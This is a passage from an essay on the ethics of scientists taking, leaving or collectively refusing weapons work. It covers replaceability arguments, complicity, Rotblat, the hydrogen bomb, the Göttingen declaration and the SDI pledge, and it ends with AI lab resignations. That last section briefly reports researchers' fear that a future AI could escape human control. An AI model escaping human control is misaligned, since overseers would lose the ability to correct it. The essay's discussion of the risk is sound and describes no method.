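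The formula also leaves out where the replacement comes from. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, points out that each replacement leaves another job open, which someone else fills, and so on down a chain. If a physicist came to Los Alamos from a radar laboratory, work on the bomb was delayed only a little, but the laboratory had one fewer physicist. To know the full effect of leaving, one would have to follow the chain to its end, which is almost never possible.

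### When the replacement is less careful

Leaving can also make a project more dangerous. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each month of delay lowers the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points, because governments have more time to agree on controls. A careful engineer leaves and delays the weapon by three months, which lowers the chance by 0.3 points. But her replacement skips safety checks, which raises the chance by one point, so her departure makes a disaster more likely by 0.7 points overall.

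The chance that a replacement would be less careful is a real reason for some people to stay, but it is also a convenient one. Almost anyone can believe they are more careful than whoever would come next, and the people who tell them so are often the ones who want to keep them. The argument also applies only if the careful person has some authority. An engineer who can stop an unsafe test may do a lot of good by staying. Rotblat measured gamma rays, so there is no reason to think his presence made anyone at Los Alamos safer.

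A person's care may not last, either. MacAskill thinks people who take morally doubtful jobs for good reasons risk burning out or coming to share their colleagues' values. He suggests declaring one's intentions publicly, so that abandoning them would be embarrassing, but nobody on a secret project could do that.

### George and the weapons laboratory

The best-known example of a dangerous replacement is fictional and comes from *Utilitarianism* (Smart and Williams, 1973). In the book, J. J. C. Smart defends utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, and Bernard Williams attacks it. Utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism, which judges acts only by their results.

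Williams imagines George, who has just earned a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, and his wife has to work, which strains the family and harms their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will continue even if George refuses, and that the job will then go to someone with no scruples who will pursue the research more zealously. He admits that he wants George partly because this other man alarms him. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the work.

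A utilitarian will say that George should obviously take the job, because his family gains and the research goes more slowly. In the formula, his replacement has an r above 1, so refusing speeds up the research.

Williams thinks this answer is wrong. He objects first to what he calls negative responsibility, the idea that I am as responsible for what I fail to prevent as for what I do. If George refuses and the other man advances the research, utilitarians count that as a result of George's refusal. But George doesn't make him do it. The other man acts on his own aims, and George's refusal only gives him the opportunity. Williams wants to keep the ordinary idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does".

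Williams's second objection concerns integrity, by which he means the connection between people's actions and their deepest convictions. Someone may build a life around a cause such as abolishing chemical weapons. Utilitarians count this commitment as one source of satisfaction among many, and tell the person to drop it whenever doing so would produce more satisfaction overall. Williams finds it absurd to demand this merely because other people's plans have changed which action would produce the most.

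Williams does not think that integrity always outweighs consequences. In his companion example, Jim, a visitor to a small South American town, finds soldiers about to shoot twenty innocent people. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim will shoot one himself. Williams supposes that the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot, though not obviously so. He does not settle why the two cases differ, but he asks whether it matters that the people at risk are present rather than hypothetical, in the future or somewhere else. This would be a weak basis for a distinction in weapons research, because a weapon's victims are just as real even though they are nearly always in the future and somewhere else while scientists are designing it.

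A consequentialist can answer that George has misunderstood his own commitment. MacAskill accepts Williams's verdict on George but argues that integrity gives no reason to act on a commitment that rests on a mistake. A campaigner may hate the idea of working for an oil company because such companies damage the climate. But if she could do more for the climate by taking the job and giving away her salary, refusing would defeat her purpose. MacAskill gives the real example of Friedrich Engels, who hated working for a capitalist firm but did it to support Karl Marx.

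This reasoning also applies to George if he wants above all for chemical weapons to kill as few people as possible, but it fails if he is committed to not making them himself. Most people who object to weapons probably care about both and have never had to choose between them.

### Jonathan Glover's bandits

Consequentialists have another answer, which is that George's adviser left things out of the calculation. Glover (2003), *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, is the Polish translation of his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". It begins with a scientist who takes a job in weapons research because someone else would otherwise do it. Glover notes that a hired killer or an overseer at a gas chamber could say the same. Few people would accept the excuse from them, but he thinks anyone who judges acts by their results will find it surprisingly hard to refute.

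He first separates it from a different excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. Suppose that 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch, and each bandit eats one villager's plateful. A week later the bandits come back with moral doubts. Each plate holds 100 beans, and nobody would notice one bean more or less, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate. In the passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013), they leave "pleased to have done no harm", although the villagers have lost all 10,000 beans, as they did the week before.

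Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, a contribution too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the total. In his example, 100 bandits each take one bean from each of 100 villagers' plates. No villager would notice one missing bean, but each bandit has eaten 100 beans and is responsible for the loss of one lunch. He contrasts this with an election, where a vote changes the result only if it tips the balance. Whether a bomb explodes is all-or-nothing, like an election result, but the date it is ready is a matter of degree. Hundreds of scientists each brought that date a little closer, so none of them could say that their share was zero because it was small.

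The beans do not refute the excuse that someone else would do the work, however. If a bandit stayed at home and another hungry man took his place, the village would lose just as many beans. To meet this excuse, Glover looks at the side-effects of taking the job:

- The scientist could do useful research elsewhere, while the person who gets the weapons job might not have looked for useful work anyway.
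- Taking the job makes weapons research look more respectable to colleagues who trust the scientist's judgement. Refusing it on principle slightly improves the moral climate of science.
- Someone who refuses can campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite.

Two of the things Glover thinks a refusal can achieve depend on other people knowing why the scientist refused. Rotblat kept silent about his reasons in 1944, so on Glover's view his refusal could achieve much less.

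Glover also considers a scientist who takes the job and commits mild sabotage by working as slowly as he can without being dismissed. MacAskill's more heroic example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, kept them inefficient on purpose, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. But Glover warns that a policy of constant lying is much harder to justify than a single lie, because people find it difficult to keep one part of the mind separate from the rest. Klaus Fuchs managed to do so for years, but his example is not encouraging.

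Glover thinks these side-effects normally give a scientist good reasons to refuse, but he accepts that the balance may favour taking the job if the scientist has little influence, a large family and almost no prospect of other work. George is in nearly this position, and Williams would not accept Glover's conclusion.

### Complicity

Anyone who finds that conclusion hard to accept needs a reason for refusing that does not depend on the outcome. Avoiding complicity in another person's wrongdoing is one such reason. In a summary of their book *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Lepora and Goodin define complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. In the book itself, they say that blame for complicity depends on how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for their act, how much the act contributes or might contribute,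 and how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

A reader's notes on the book, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, turn this into a formula:

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R stands for responsibility, B for the badness of the main wrong, C for the contribution and S for shared purpose. If R is zero, there is no blame. The Quaker assistant in Liverpool contributed to the bomb research but was not to blame, because he did not know what it was. S can be zero without removing the blame. If the bombing was wrong, a physicist who hoped the government would only demonstrate the bomb, but knew it would probably destroy a city, still contributed to that wrong.

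Being replaceable only partly reduces a scientist's complicity. The review *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin* lists several factors that the book uses to measure complicity, among them how essential and how central the act was, how close it was to the wrong, and whether it was irreversible. A replaceable scientist was not essential, but still did the work. If the bombing of Hiroshima was wrong, the people who knowingly helped to build the bomb share some blame for it, even if none of them was indispensable.

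A consequentialist will object that a replaceable person's contribution leaves the victims no worse off. 80,000 Hours generally gives weight to consequences, but it has a good answer to this. If a hitman is about to shoot someone, it is still wrong to shoot the victim first. Jim's case is consistent with that answer. The man he shoots would have died anyway, but only saving the nineteen others could justify the shot. Anyone who defends taking part because they are replaceable therefore needs to show that it does some good, not just that it makes no difference.

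Avoiding complicity is a reason to leave only if the project is wrong, so it gave no reason to someone like Val Fitch, who thought the bomb would end the war. Leaving also cannot undo earlier contributions. Rotblat had helped start the British research, and he still felt responsible for that after he left.

### Does leaving only keep one's own hands clean?

Glover doubts that a person should put so much weight on their own part in events. His example is Solzhenitsyn's remark, in his Nobel speech, that a brave person's simple step is to take no part in lies, so that even if lies come into the world and rule it, they do so without that person's help. Glover replies that people who live by this keep their hands clean, but others will probably suffer for it. He recalls a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* about a wicked old woman in a lake of fire. An angel is pulling her out with an onion,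 the only thing she ever gave away, when the other sinners take hold of it too. She kicks them off, shouting that it is her onion, and it breaks.

Williams had anticipated the charge, which he called "self-indulgent squeamishness". A utilitarian will treat any disgust George feels at the idea of making weapons as an unpleasant experience that he ought to put up with for everyone's sake. But for George, the disgust expresses a belief that the work is wrong. Critics who call him squeamish are assuming that he should look at his feelings as a utilitarian would, which is the point in dispute, and they have not shown that his belief is false.

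Glover accepts that this makes sense but thinks it proves less than Williams wants. People can examine a moral feeling, decide it doesn't fit with their other beliefs, and discount it without losing their integrity. An atheist who grew up going to church may feel guilty about lying in bed on Sunday morning, and would be right to ignore the guilt. Glover also thinks we confuse admiring people with agreeing with them. When a man can't bring himself to shoot and nineteen people die as a result, he has an admirable trait that has too much power over him.

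Glover's charge applies only if someone else is harmed so that the refuser can keep his hands clean. If Jim refuses, nineteen people die whom he could have saved. George's refusal might harm people too, if the keener chemist would produce deadlier weapons and some government would use them. It is hard to name anyone harmed by Rotblat's leaving. It did not expose the Allies to a German bomb, since he left because he believed there was none, and nothing suggests that his successor was more dangerous. He also did not leave to look virtuous, since he hid his reason from the public for forty years.

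The charge has more force against people who refused while Hitler might still have been building a bomb, because if their work had been needed, others would have suffered because of their refusal. Born could answer that taking part would have harmed the people of a German city.

### When the reason for joining has gone

Rotblat's daily work did not change after Chadwick told him that Germany was not building a bomb. But without a German bomb to deter, he was helping to make a terrible weapon for purposes he had never accepted.

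Being replaceable could not give Rotblat a reason to stay. If someone else would do the work, leaving might be futile, but a futile act can be harmless. George, the chemist in Bernard Williams's thought experiment, had a family to support and could keep a more zealous chemist out of the weapons job he was offered. Rotblat had a job waiting in Liverpool and wanted to go home.

The argument also has to apply to the good a person does as well as the harm. A scientist may say in 1942 that the Allies need him to beat Hitler, and in 1945 that his part in Hiroshima does not count because others would have done the work. Both claims could be true if the laboratory had become much easier to staff in between. Otherwise he is applying the argument selectively, because if he was replaceable all along, his work also made little difference against Hitler.

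Leaving is harder to justify when the original danger remains, because the person is withdrawing help they think necessary. They need a stronger objection than unease about the work. For example, they may have learned that the government plans to use the weapon on civilians, or have come to think that nobody should use it at all. If they are also hard to replace, other people may suffer for their decision. In these circumstances, staying to argue or handing over the work slowly is easier to defend than it was for Rotblat.

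Many Americans at Los Alamos were in neither position, because they had joined to build the bomb before Germany did and stayed to defeat Japan. Staying for a new reason is not dishonest if the person would also have joined for that reason.

### An oath for scientists

Late in life, Rotblat wanted scientists to think about these questions before they took a job. He discussed their responsibilities in his Nobel lecture in Oslo on 10 December 1995, published as *Remember Your Humanity*. Biosafety Now's *Nuclear Parallels* quotes his call for ethical guidelines, "perhaps in the form of a voluntary Hippocratic Oath". He also said that whistle-blowing should become part of the scientist's ethos, and he admitted that whistle-blowers might suffer greatly for it. Underwood traces the idea of an oath to the influence of Rotblat's old professor, Ludwik Wertenstein.

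Rotblat repeated the proposal at the Royal Society two years later, according to Physics World's *Nobel Prize winner calls for ethics oath* (1997). The society had shown little enthusiasm when Max Born suggested a code of ethics after the war. This time its former president, Michael Atiyah, opened the meeting by arguing that scientists have a greater responsibility than the average citizen, because they can interpret complex data and so have a duty to warn others of dangers.

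In 1999, in the journal *Science*, Rotblat supported a pledge that the American student branch of Pugwash had started. Those who sign it promise to consider the ethical implications of their work before they act. Their central promise is not to use their education "for any purpose intended to harm human beings" or the environment. Rotblat wanted students to take an oath like this when they received a science degree. Writing for young scientists, he claimed only that it would have symbolic value and might make them think.

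In a 2002 essay for the Nobel Prize's website, the biologist Lewis Wolpert argued against the pledge on the grounds that knowledge is neither good nor bad and that nobody can predict how others will apply it. For example, in the 1960s biologists put the nuclei of adult frog cells into eggs to find out whether the genes still worked, and the frogs that grew were incidentally clones. This is a fair objection to holding scientists responsible for every later use of a discovery, and it would excuse Hahn and Strassmann. But it does not answer the pledge's central sentence, which concerns intended harm, and everyone at Los Alamos who knew about the bomb knew what it was for.

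Wolpert also complained that the pledge would keep scientists out of all military work. If Western physicists had refused to build the bomb, and Germany had built one and won the war, would anyone have praised the physicists' lofty morals? Rotblat could not easily dismiss this, since fear of a German bomb had led him to work on one. He could have replied that he had intended to deter a war crime, not to harm anyone. But almost any weapons designer could say the same and sign the pledge with a clear conscience, so it would rule out very little.

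Basic research is harder still to classify. *The Manhattan Project Shows Scientists' Moral and Ethical Responsibilities*, a physicist's opinion piece in Scientific American, suggests that most physicists would object if asked to build a weapon, but find it difficult to refuse military money for work they already want to do. In 2021 the US Department of Defense received $17 billion for science and technology, twice the budget of the National Science Foundation. Better atomic clocks improve both satellite navigation and missile accuracy, and a student cannot tell from the pledge whether to work on them.

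Wolpert's remaining objection is that scientists have no right to make ethical decisions for the public. He thinks they should publish what they know and its possible uses, and leave the rest to elected representatives. This objection has some force against leaking or sabotage, but a scientist who declines a job decides nothing for anyone else. Wolpert's advice is also of little use to someone on a secret project, who cannot publish anything about it.

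The replaceability argument also suggests that an oath would not make weapons laboratories hard to staff unless it bound a large share of qualified scientists. The people most likely to keep an oath already have scruples, and if only they stay out, the jobs will go to people like George's rival.

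## What happens when scientists refuse together?

No group of physicists has clearly stopped a nuclear weapon by refusing together, though a joint refusal can stop a project that a single departure would hardly slow. The closest any group came to success was in 1957, when eighteen West German physicists refused to work on nuclear weapons. West Germany never built a bomb, but its government had other reasons not to.

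### Why numbers matter

Suppose a team of 20 needs at least 12 people to finish a weapon. If eight refuse, the other 12 will still finish it. If a ninth refuses, the work stops. Someone who refuses alone sees no result and may decide that refusing is pointless, although the same refusal would stop the work if eight colleagues had already refused.

If each member has the same chance p of refusing, and they all decide independently, then

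chance of at least 9 refusals = the sum, for k from 9 to 20, of C(20, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of 20.

| Chance that each person refuses | Average number of refusals | Chance that the work stops |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 0.006% |
| 30% | 6 | 11% |
| 50% | 10 | 75% |

If each person becomes five times as likely to refuse, a stoppage becomes more than 12,000 times as likely. A campaign among scientists can therefore have no visible effect for a long time and then suddenly have a large one.

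More scientists must refuse to stop the work if the government can replace those who do. If it can find four qualified outsiders, it takes 13 refusals, and even when each person has a 50 percent chance of refusing, the chance that enough will refuse is only 13 percent.

People in a laboratory also watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. In the extreme case, all 20 copy one respected senior colleague, and the work stops whenever that person refuses. The three chances of a stoppage in the table then become 10, 30 and 50 percent. Imitation makes a stoppage much more likely when few people would refuse on their own, and less likely when many would. It also gives recruiters a reason to concentrate on the leaders.

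One way to use scientists' tendency to imitate each other is a conditional pledge, in which each person promises to refuse only if at least eight others do. Nobody then has to give up a job by refusing alone.

### Two people who refused alone

The Soviet physicist Peter (Pyotr) Kapitsa acted alone when he asked Stalin in late 1945 to release him from the bomb project. He had joined the project's leadership that August. According to Nuremberg.media's *Soviet Physicist Pyotr Kapitsa Arrested* (2021), he and Igor Kurchatov were the only scientists on a body that Lavrenti Beria chaired. Kapitsa lost the directorship of his institute on 17 August 1946.

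Whether Kapitsa left for reasons of conscience is disputed. Western newspapers later took him for a conscientious objector. Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Dr. Kapitsa, Famed Jewish Scientist, Reported Now Free in Russia* repeats a New York Times story that he had refused to work on nuclear weapons and insisted on judging the direction of his own research. Nikita Khrushchev also remembered him refusing military work, but the reason Khrushchev gave concerns secrecy rather than killing. In his account, which appears in Time's *Troubles with Intellectuals*, Kapitsa said that scientists are like artists and want people to talk about their work.

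Kapitsa's assistant, Rubinin (1992), said that Kapitsa started the conflict with Beria after Hiroshima and could not work under him because of how the authorities treated scientists. Kapitsa's son told PBS much the same. Kapitsa denied having a moral motive, but his denial is not conclusive because admitting to one would have been dangerous. Still, the evidence for a quarrel is stronger than the evidence for a moral motive. The project continued under Kurchatov and tested a bomb three years after Kapitsa's dismissal.

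Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worked on the automatic aiming of anti-aircraft guns during the war. When a researcher at an aircraft company later asked him for a copy of a wartime paper on controlled missiles, Wiener refused in an open letter, which the *Atlantic Monthly* published in January 1947. He argued that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, giving out scientific information was not necessarily innocent. According to Strand's *The ‘Rebellious Scientist’ Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut*, he made national news the same month by cancelling a talk at a conference on calculating machines because the military was paying for it.

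Wiener's refusal kept very little from anyone, because a government organisation owned the paper and the researcher could apply there, as Wiener (1947) pointed out in the letter itself. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a column in a left-wing newspaper, called the refusal honourable but "of limited utility", and added that Wiener knew this. Missile research continued, but Wiener did tell other scientists that a respected colleague had refused, and why, which nobody at Los Alamos had learned from Rotblat.

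### The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1951

Many more physicists had doubts about the hydrogen bomb, and several of the best refused to work on it. After the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, Edward Teller and others pressed for a crash programme to build the weapon, called the Super. Teller went to see Hans Bethe, who was seriously considering returning to Los Alamos.

Bethe changed his mind after talking to two other physicists, Victor Weisskopf and George Placzek. He and Weisskopf agreed that even if America won a war with hydrogen bombs, the world afterwards would not be one they wanted to preserve. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) reports that the three were so agitated that Placzek and Weisskopf went home in each other's coats and Bethe missed his plane.

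At the end of October the General Advisory Committee, the panel of scientists and engineers that advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, met under Oppenheimer. All eight members present opposed the Super, although the committee had supported slow work on it since 1947. Six wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally. Fermi and Rabi wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge would be fairly safe without inspectors, because a country would have to test such a bomb and the test would probably be detectable. During the discussion Rabi predicted that the government would go ahead anyway and said the only question was who would be willing to join in.

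He was right about the government. On 31 January 1950 President Truman approved the work after a seven-minute meeting. A poll around that time found 73 percent of Americans in favour and 18 percent against. Truman had already forbidden government employees and scientific advisers to discuss the subject in public, and he kept that order in force. When the advisory committee heard the news, some members asked whether they should resign. David Lilienthal, the commission's outgoing chairman, talked them out of it. If eight members had resigned together, the public would have learned of their objections despite the gag order, though given the poll this might not have changed Truman's mind.

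No organised refusal followed. In early February twelve prominent physicists, led by Bethe, asked the government to promise never to use a hydrogen bomb first, but they did not jointly promise not to build one. According to Papers Past's *Hydrogen Bomb*, they said no nation had the right to use such a bomb, "no matter how righteous is its cause". The Harvard geologist Mather (1950) spoke of an "informal vow" by some scientists to avoid research whose basic purpose was destruction, and said the commission was finding it extremely difficult to staff the project.

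The director of Los Alamos, Norris Bradbury, had the same trouble. Bethe wrote to him on 14 February that developing the weapon was "morally wrong and unwise for our national security", though he might reconsider if war broke out. Bradbury listed Richard Feynman as "pretty definitely 'no'". He wrote that Julian Schwinger, another leading theorist, "won't come as things stand now". Bradbury thought Schwinger might come if James Conant, the president of Harvard and a member of the advisory committee, indicated that it was appropriate. In a cable to Washington, Bradbury blamed the lack of enthusiasm among Oppenheimer, Bethe, Weisskopf "and others whom they influence". Teller also thought a change of heart by Conant or Oppenheimer would bring in recruits. Both men assumed that physicists copied their leaders, much as in the invented example. They did not record each person's reasons, so some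 of the people on Bradbury's list may simply have preferred their own research.

John Wheeler, a Princeton physicist who had joined the project reluctantly, wrote that since "the men won't come to the work", he would take the work to them. He opened a branch at Princeton in May 1951. He tried to win over Feynman, his former student, by putting the chance of war by September at 40 percent or more, but Feynman declined.

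The refusals probably delayed the hydrogen bomb little, although someone like Feynman might conceivably have solved its main problem sooner. Lewis Strauss, a former commissioner who had campaigned for the bomb, complained that the project's small staff and unpopularity among physicists had held it back. But the project had stalled because the original design would not have worked and nobody had a better idea. In 1950 Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam calculated that the reaction would die out. In Atomic Archive's *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, a witness at Oppenheimer's 1954 security hearing said that adding people in 1950 would not have produced any more progress. In March 1951 Teller and Ulam solved the main problem by proposing to use radiation from a fission bomb to compress the hydrogen fuel instead of merely heating it.

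By then much of the opposition had collapsed. The Korean War began in June 1950, and Bethe, who had made an exception for war, agreed to act as a consultant, though Los Alamos National Laboratory quotes him as saying that his "chief desire was to clinch the argument that the H-bomb would not work". Once Teller and Ulam had shown how it could work, he assumed the Soviets would find the method too. According to *Hans in War and Peace* (Garwin and Gottfried, 2005), he led a theoretical group at Los Alamos and spent more than a year there between 1951 and 1953. Fermi and Rabi also worked on the bomb, at least part-time. The United States tested the first full-scale device in the autumn of 1952.

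One reason Bethe gave for his return was, "If I didn't work on the bomb somebody else would," according to the encyclopedia entry *Bethe, Hans*. He added that he sometimes wished he were a more consistent idealist. The argument that others would do the work was weaker for him than for almost anyone else, because he had been one of the hardest people in the country to replace and his refusal had influenced others. His worry about the Soviet Union was a better reason. In 1954 he still called the development of the bomb a calamity.

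The government could not easily have given the opponents what they wanted. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, asked how anyone could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm "by example". Fermi and Rabi's proposal avoided that problem but needed Soviet consent. Garwin and Gottfried cite Andrei Sakharov's memoirs as evidence that Soviet leaders would never have considered it. In a March 1950 poll, after Truman had already made his decision, 68 percent of Americans wanted to seek international control before going ahead, though most expected the attempt to fail.

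### The Göttingen declaration, 1957

In 1956 and 1957 Konrad Adenauer's West German government wanted to equip its new army with tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for battlefield use. On 12 April 1957 the country's main newspapers printed a protest by eighteen nuclear physicists. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had drafted it with help from Max Born. Otto Hahn signed it, as did Werner Heisenberg, who had once claimed that in 1939 twelve people could have prevented the atomic bomb by mutual agreement.

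In the *Göttingen Declaration* (Bopp, Born and colleagues, 1957), the eighteen explained that one tactical weapon could do as much damage as an ordinary atomic bomb. They accepted that fear of the hydrogen bomb helped to keep the peace, but did not trust it to do so for ever. They called for a small country like West Germany to "voluntarily do without all kinds of nuclear weapons", in the University of Göttingen's translation. They refused to help make, test or use such weapons, but said they would go on working on peaceful atomic energy.

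The physicists first raised their concern with members of the government, and went to the newspapers when that failed. *Atomwaffen für die Bundeswehr?*, a German article on the declaration, notes that Hahn was a deputy chairman of the government's Atomic Commission and that Heisenberg represented atomic scientists on it. Franz Josef Strauss, the commission's first chairman, had since become defence minister. Adenauer could hardly dismiss the physicists as outsiders or pacifists, because his own government had chosen some of them as advisers.

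West Germany never became a nuclear power. In *Physik und Verantwortung* (2007), a press release for the declaration's fiftieth anniversary, the German physicists' society, the Deutsche Physikalische Gesellschaft, credits the debate that followed the declaration with contributing substantially to this. But the society has an interest in saying so, and Adenauer had already promised his allies in 1954 that West Germany would not make atomic weapons on its own soil. In March 1958, less than a year after the declaration, parliament still voted to equip the army for nuclear weapons, and the army trained with American warheads that stayed in American custody.

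The refusal could not stop that plan, since West Germany did not need its own physicists to accept American warheads. The Spectator's *Adenauer and the Gottingen Veto* (1957) read the refusal as a hint that the eighteen would not cooperate if the government tried to produce a German bomb. Their refusal would have made such a programme much harder, because few other Germans had the same experience. It may well have helped prevent a German bomb, but American protection and the promise to the allies were strong reasons not to build one anyway.

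In a dissertation on the declaration, Lorenz finds that the eighteen showed "unity in action" but had diverse motives. According to Kollert (2000), almost the same people went on to found an association of German scientists two years after it.

### The Star Wars pledge, 1985 and 1986

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for a defence against nuclear missiles. The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), was soon nicknamed Star Wars because many of its proposed weapons would operate in space. In spring 1985 its managers began recruiting university researchers. They received about 3,000 inquiries and advertised the response as overwhelming.

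Physicists David Wright and Lisbeth Gronlund drew up a pledge at Cornell, and their colleagues John Kogut and Michael Weissman started one at the University of Illinois. Signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", in the wording published by the American Physical Society. They wanted to persuade the public and Congress to stop supporting the programme. They argued that academics who took the money would make a dubious project look respectable. One of Glover's reasons for refusing weapons work is similar.

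The pledge grew quickly:

- By October 1985 it had reached more than 40 campuses, and The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985) reported that most of the physics faculty had signed at 12 of them.
- By May 1986 the organisers counted 6,500 signers: 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students. They included 57 percent of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments, according to Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*.
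- In The Scientist's *U.K. Petition Rejects SDI*, more than 500 British scientists had made a similar promise.

People who dislike a programme are the most likely to sign a petition against it, so the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, paid for a random survey of 549 American physicists. Physics Today (1986) reported that those surveyed opposed SDI by nearly two to one. About 90 scientists formed a group to support the research, according to Physics Today's *APS groups discuss SDI impact on physics*. Its members included Wheeler and two other veterans of the wartime project, Harold Agnew and William Nierenberg.

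A refusal by 57 percent would have stopped the invented team of 20, but it did not stop SDI. The programme depended far more on companies and weapons laboratories than on university physicists, and it could also hire academics from other fields. One of the pledges began at Cornell, but Charles's *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* describes an electrical engineer there who used SDI money to study how to grow semiconductor crystals. Many signers probably gave up nothing, because they would never have applied for SDI money.

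The government never built the shield, and it closed SDI under that name in 1993. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, and the technical problems remained. The pledge may have encouraged doubts in Congress, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the technical criticism scientists published at the same time. Bethe, Garwin, Gottfried and others argued that an enemy could defeat the system more cheaply than the United States could build it. Garwin and Gottfried recall members of Congress holding up their report while questioning officials. They corrected a serious error in that report about the number of satellites needed, but its conclusion still held.

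### What favoured success

The table sets the five cases against four conditions that could help a refusal succeed.

| | Did the public hear the reason? | Were the skills scarce? | Was there peace? | Could politicians meet the demand? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapitsa, 1945 | No, he wrote to Stalin | Partly, but Kurchatov carried on | Yes | He did not ask Stalin to give up the bomb | Soviet test in 1949 |
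| Wiener, 1947 | Yes | No, the government owned the paper | Yes | He asked only to stay out | Missile work continued |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–51 | Partly, because of the gag order | Yes | Only until June 1950 | Only by risking a Soviet lead | American test in 1952 |
| Göttingen, 1957 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under American protection | No German bomb, but American warheads |
| SDI, 1985–86 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, Congress could cut the money | Research continued, no shield |

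Only the Göttingen physicists had all four conditions in their favour, and their government had other reasons to do as they asked. Five cases are too few to show how much each condition matters. But comparing the Göttingen physicists with those who opposed the hydrogen bomb suggests that it matters whether a government can do without the weapon. Both groups included famous physicists who would have been hard to replace, but Adenauer could give up a German bomb and still rely on American ones, while Truman had no stronger ally to rely on if he gave up the hydrogen bomb.

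Scientists with scarce skills can delay a project by refusing together only while it still needs those skills. If the Chicago scientists who wanted Japan to get another chance to surrender had all stopped work in July 1945, the bombs would probably still have been ready on time, because their laboratory had largely finished its share of the work. A joint refusal at Los Alamos in 1944 could have caused real delay, but war and secrecy made one very unlikely.

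### Should a group have a veto?

Joint refusal raises a moral problem that Rotblat's departure did not, because if enough scientists refuse together, they can block a policy that an elected government has chosen and most voters support. Most Americans supported the hydrogen bomb, for example. Teller argued in 1950 that the American people and their representatives, not scientists, should decide whether to build it. Ulam said he felt safer with such matters in the hands of scientists than of "demagogues or jingoists".

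Colleagues can also come under pressure. Jack Ruina had deep doubts about SDI, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he urged extreme caution about pressing other academics to turn down its money. According to *Physics Today*, some opponents at Cornell wanted the university to ban SDI research from campus but gave up the idea. Unlike a pledge, a ban would have taken the decision away from people who disagreed.

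An open refusal is still much easier to defend than secret sabotage by the same people. The government knows what it has lost and can argue, offer better terms or recruit others, and voters can judge the reasons. Knowing how to make a weapon doesn't by itself oblige anyone to make one for the state. Bethe came round to this view in 1995, fifty years after Hiroshima, when he called on scientists in all countries to stop work on nuclear weapons. He also had a practical reason for addressing all countries, since he had returned to work on the hydrogen bomb in 1951 because he expected Soviet physicists to build one.

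## What have resignations from AI laboratories shown?

Researchers who resigned from AI companies because they feared a catastrophe have made that fear much better known, but no resignation has clearly slowed a company down. The main companies are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable AI systems. Their former staff usually fear that a future system, cleverer than people and able to improve itself, will escape human control. Most of them could say at once why they had left, unlike Rotblat, whom the Army ordered to keep quiet.

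### Protests and departures before 2026

The industry's best-known staff protest was over Google's work on Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. In 2018 thousands of employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. That June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The letter and the resignations came within weeks of each other, so nobody can separate their effects. Other contractors carried on the work, and Google dropped its promise not to use AI for weapons in 2025.

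Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Hinton put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent. He was 75 and said that Google had behaved responsibly, so he was not protesting against his employer. He also told The New York Times that he consoled himself with the usual excuse that somebody else would have done his work if he hadn't, which Hans Bethe had also said about the hydrogen bomb.

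Two people who left OpenAI in 2024 were more critical of the company. Daniel Kokotajlo left in April because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. Jan Leike left in May, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He and Ilya Sutskever, who left the same week, had led the team looking for ways to control systems more capable than people. The South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* notes that OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike joined Anthropic later in May.

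When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, the company was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not reveal that the promise existed. Kokotajlo refused, although by his own account the shares made up most of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox reported the terms in May 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's shares. OpenAI removed the clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it. Kokotajlo's refusal and the Vox report changed a company rule within days, though the rule covered only what people could say about OpenAI's work.

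In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked all such companies to give up agreements of this kind. The Hill reported that six of them signed anonymously. The 13 argued that, without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements barred them from raising their concerns with anyone except the companies.

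### The resignations of 2026

Newspapers often group the departures of 2026 together, but the reasons people gave were quite different:

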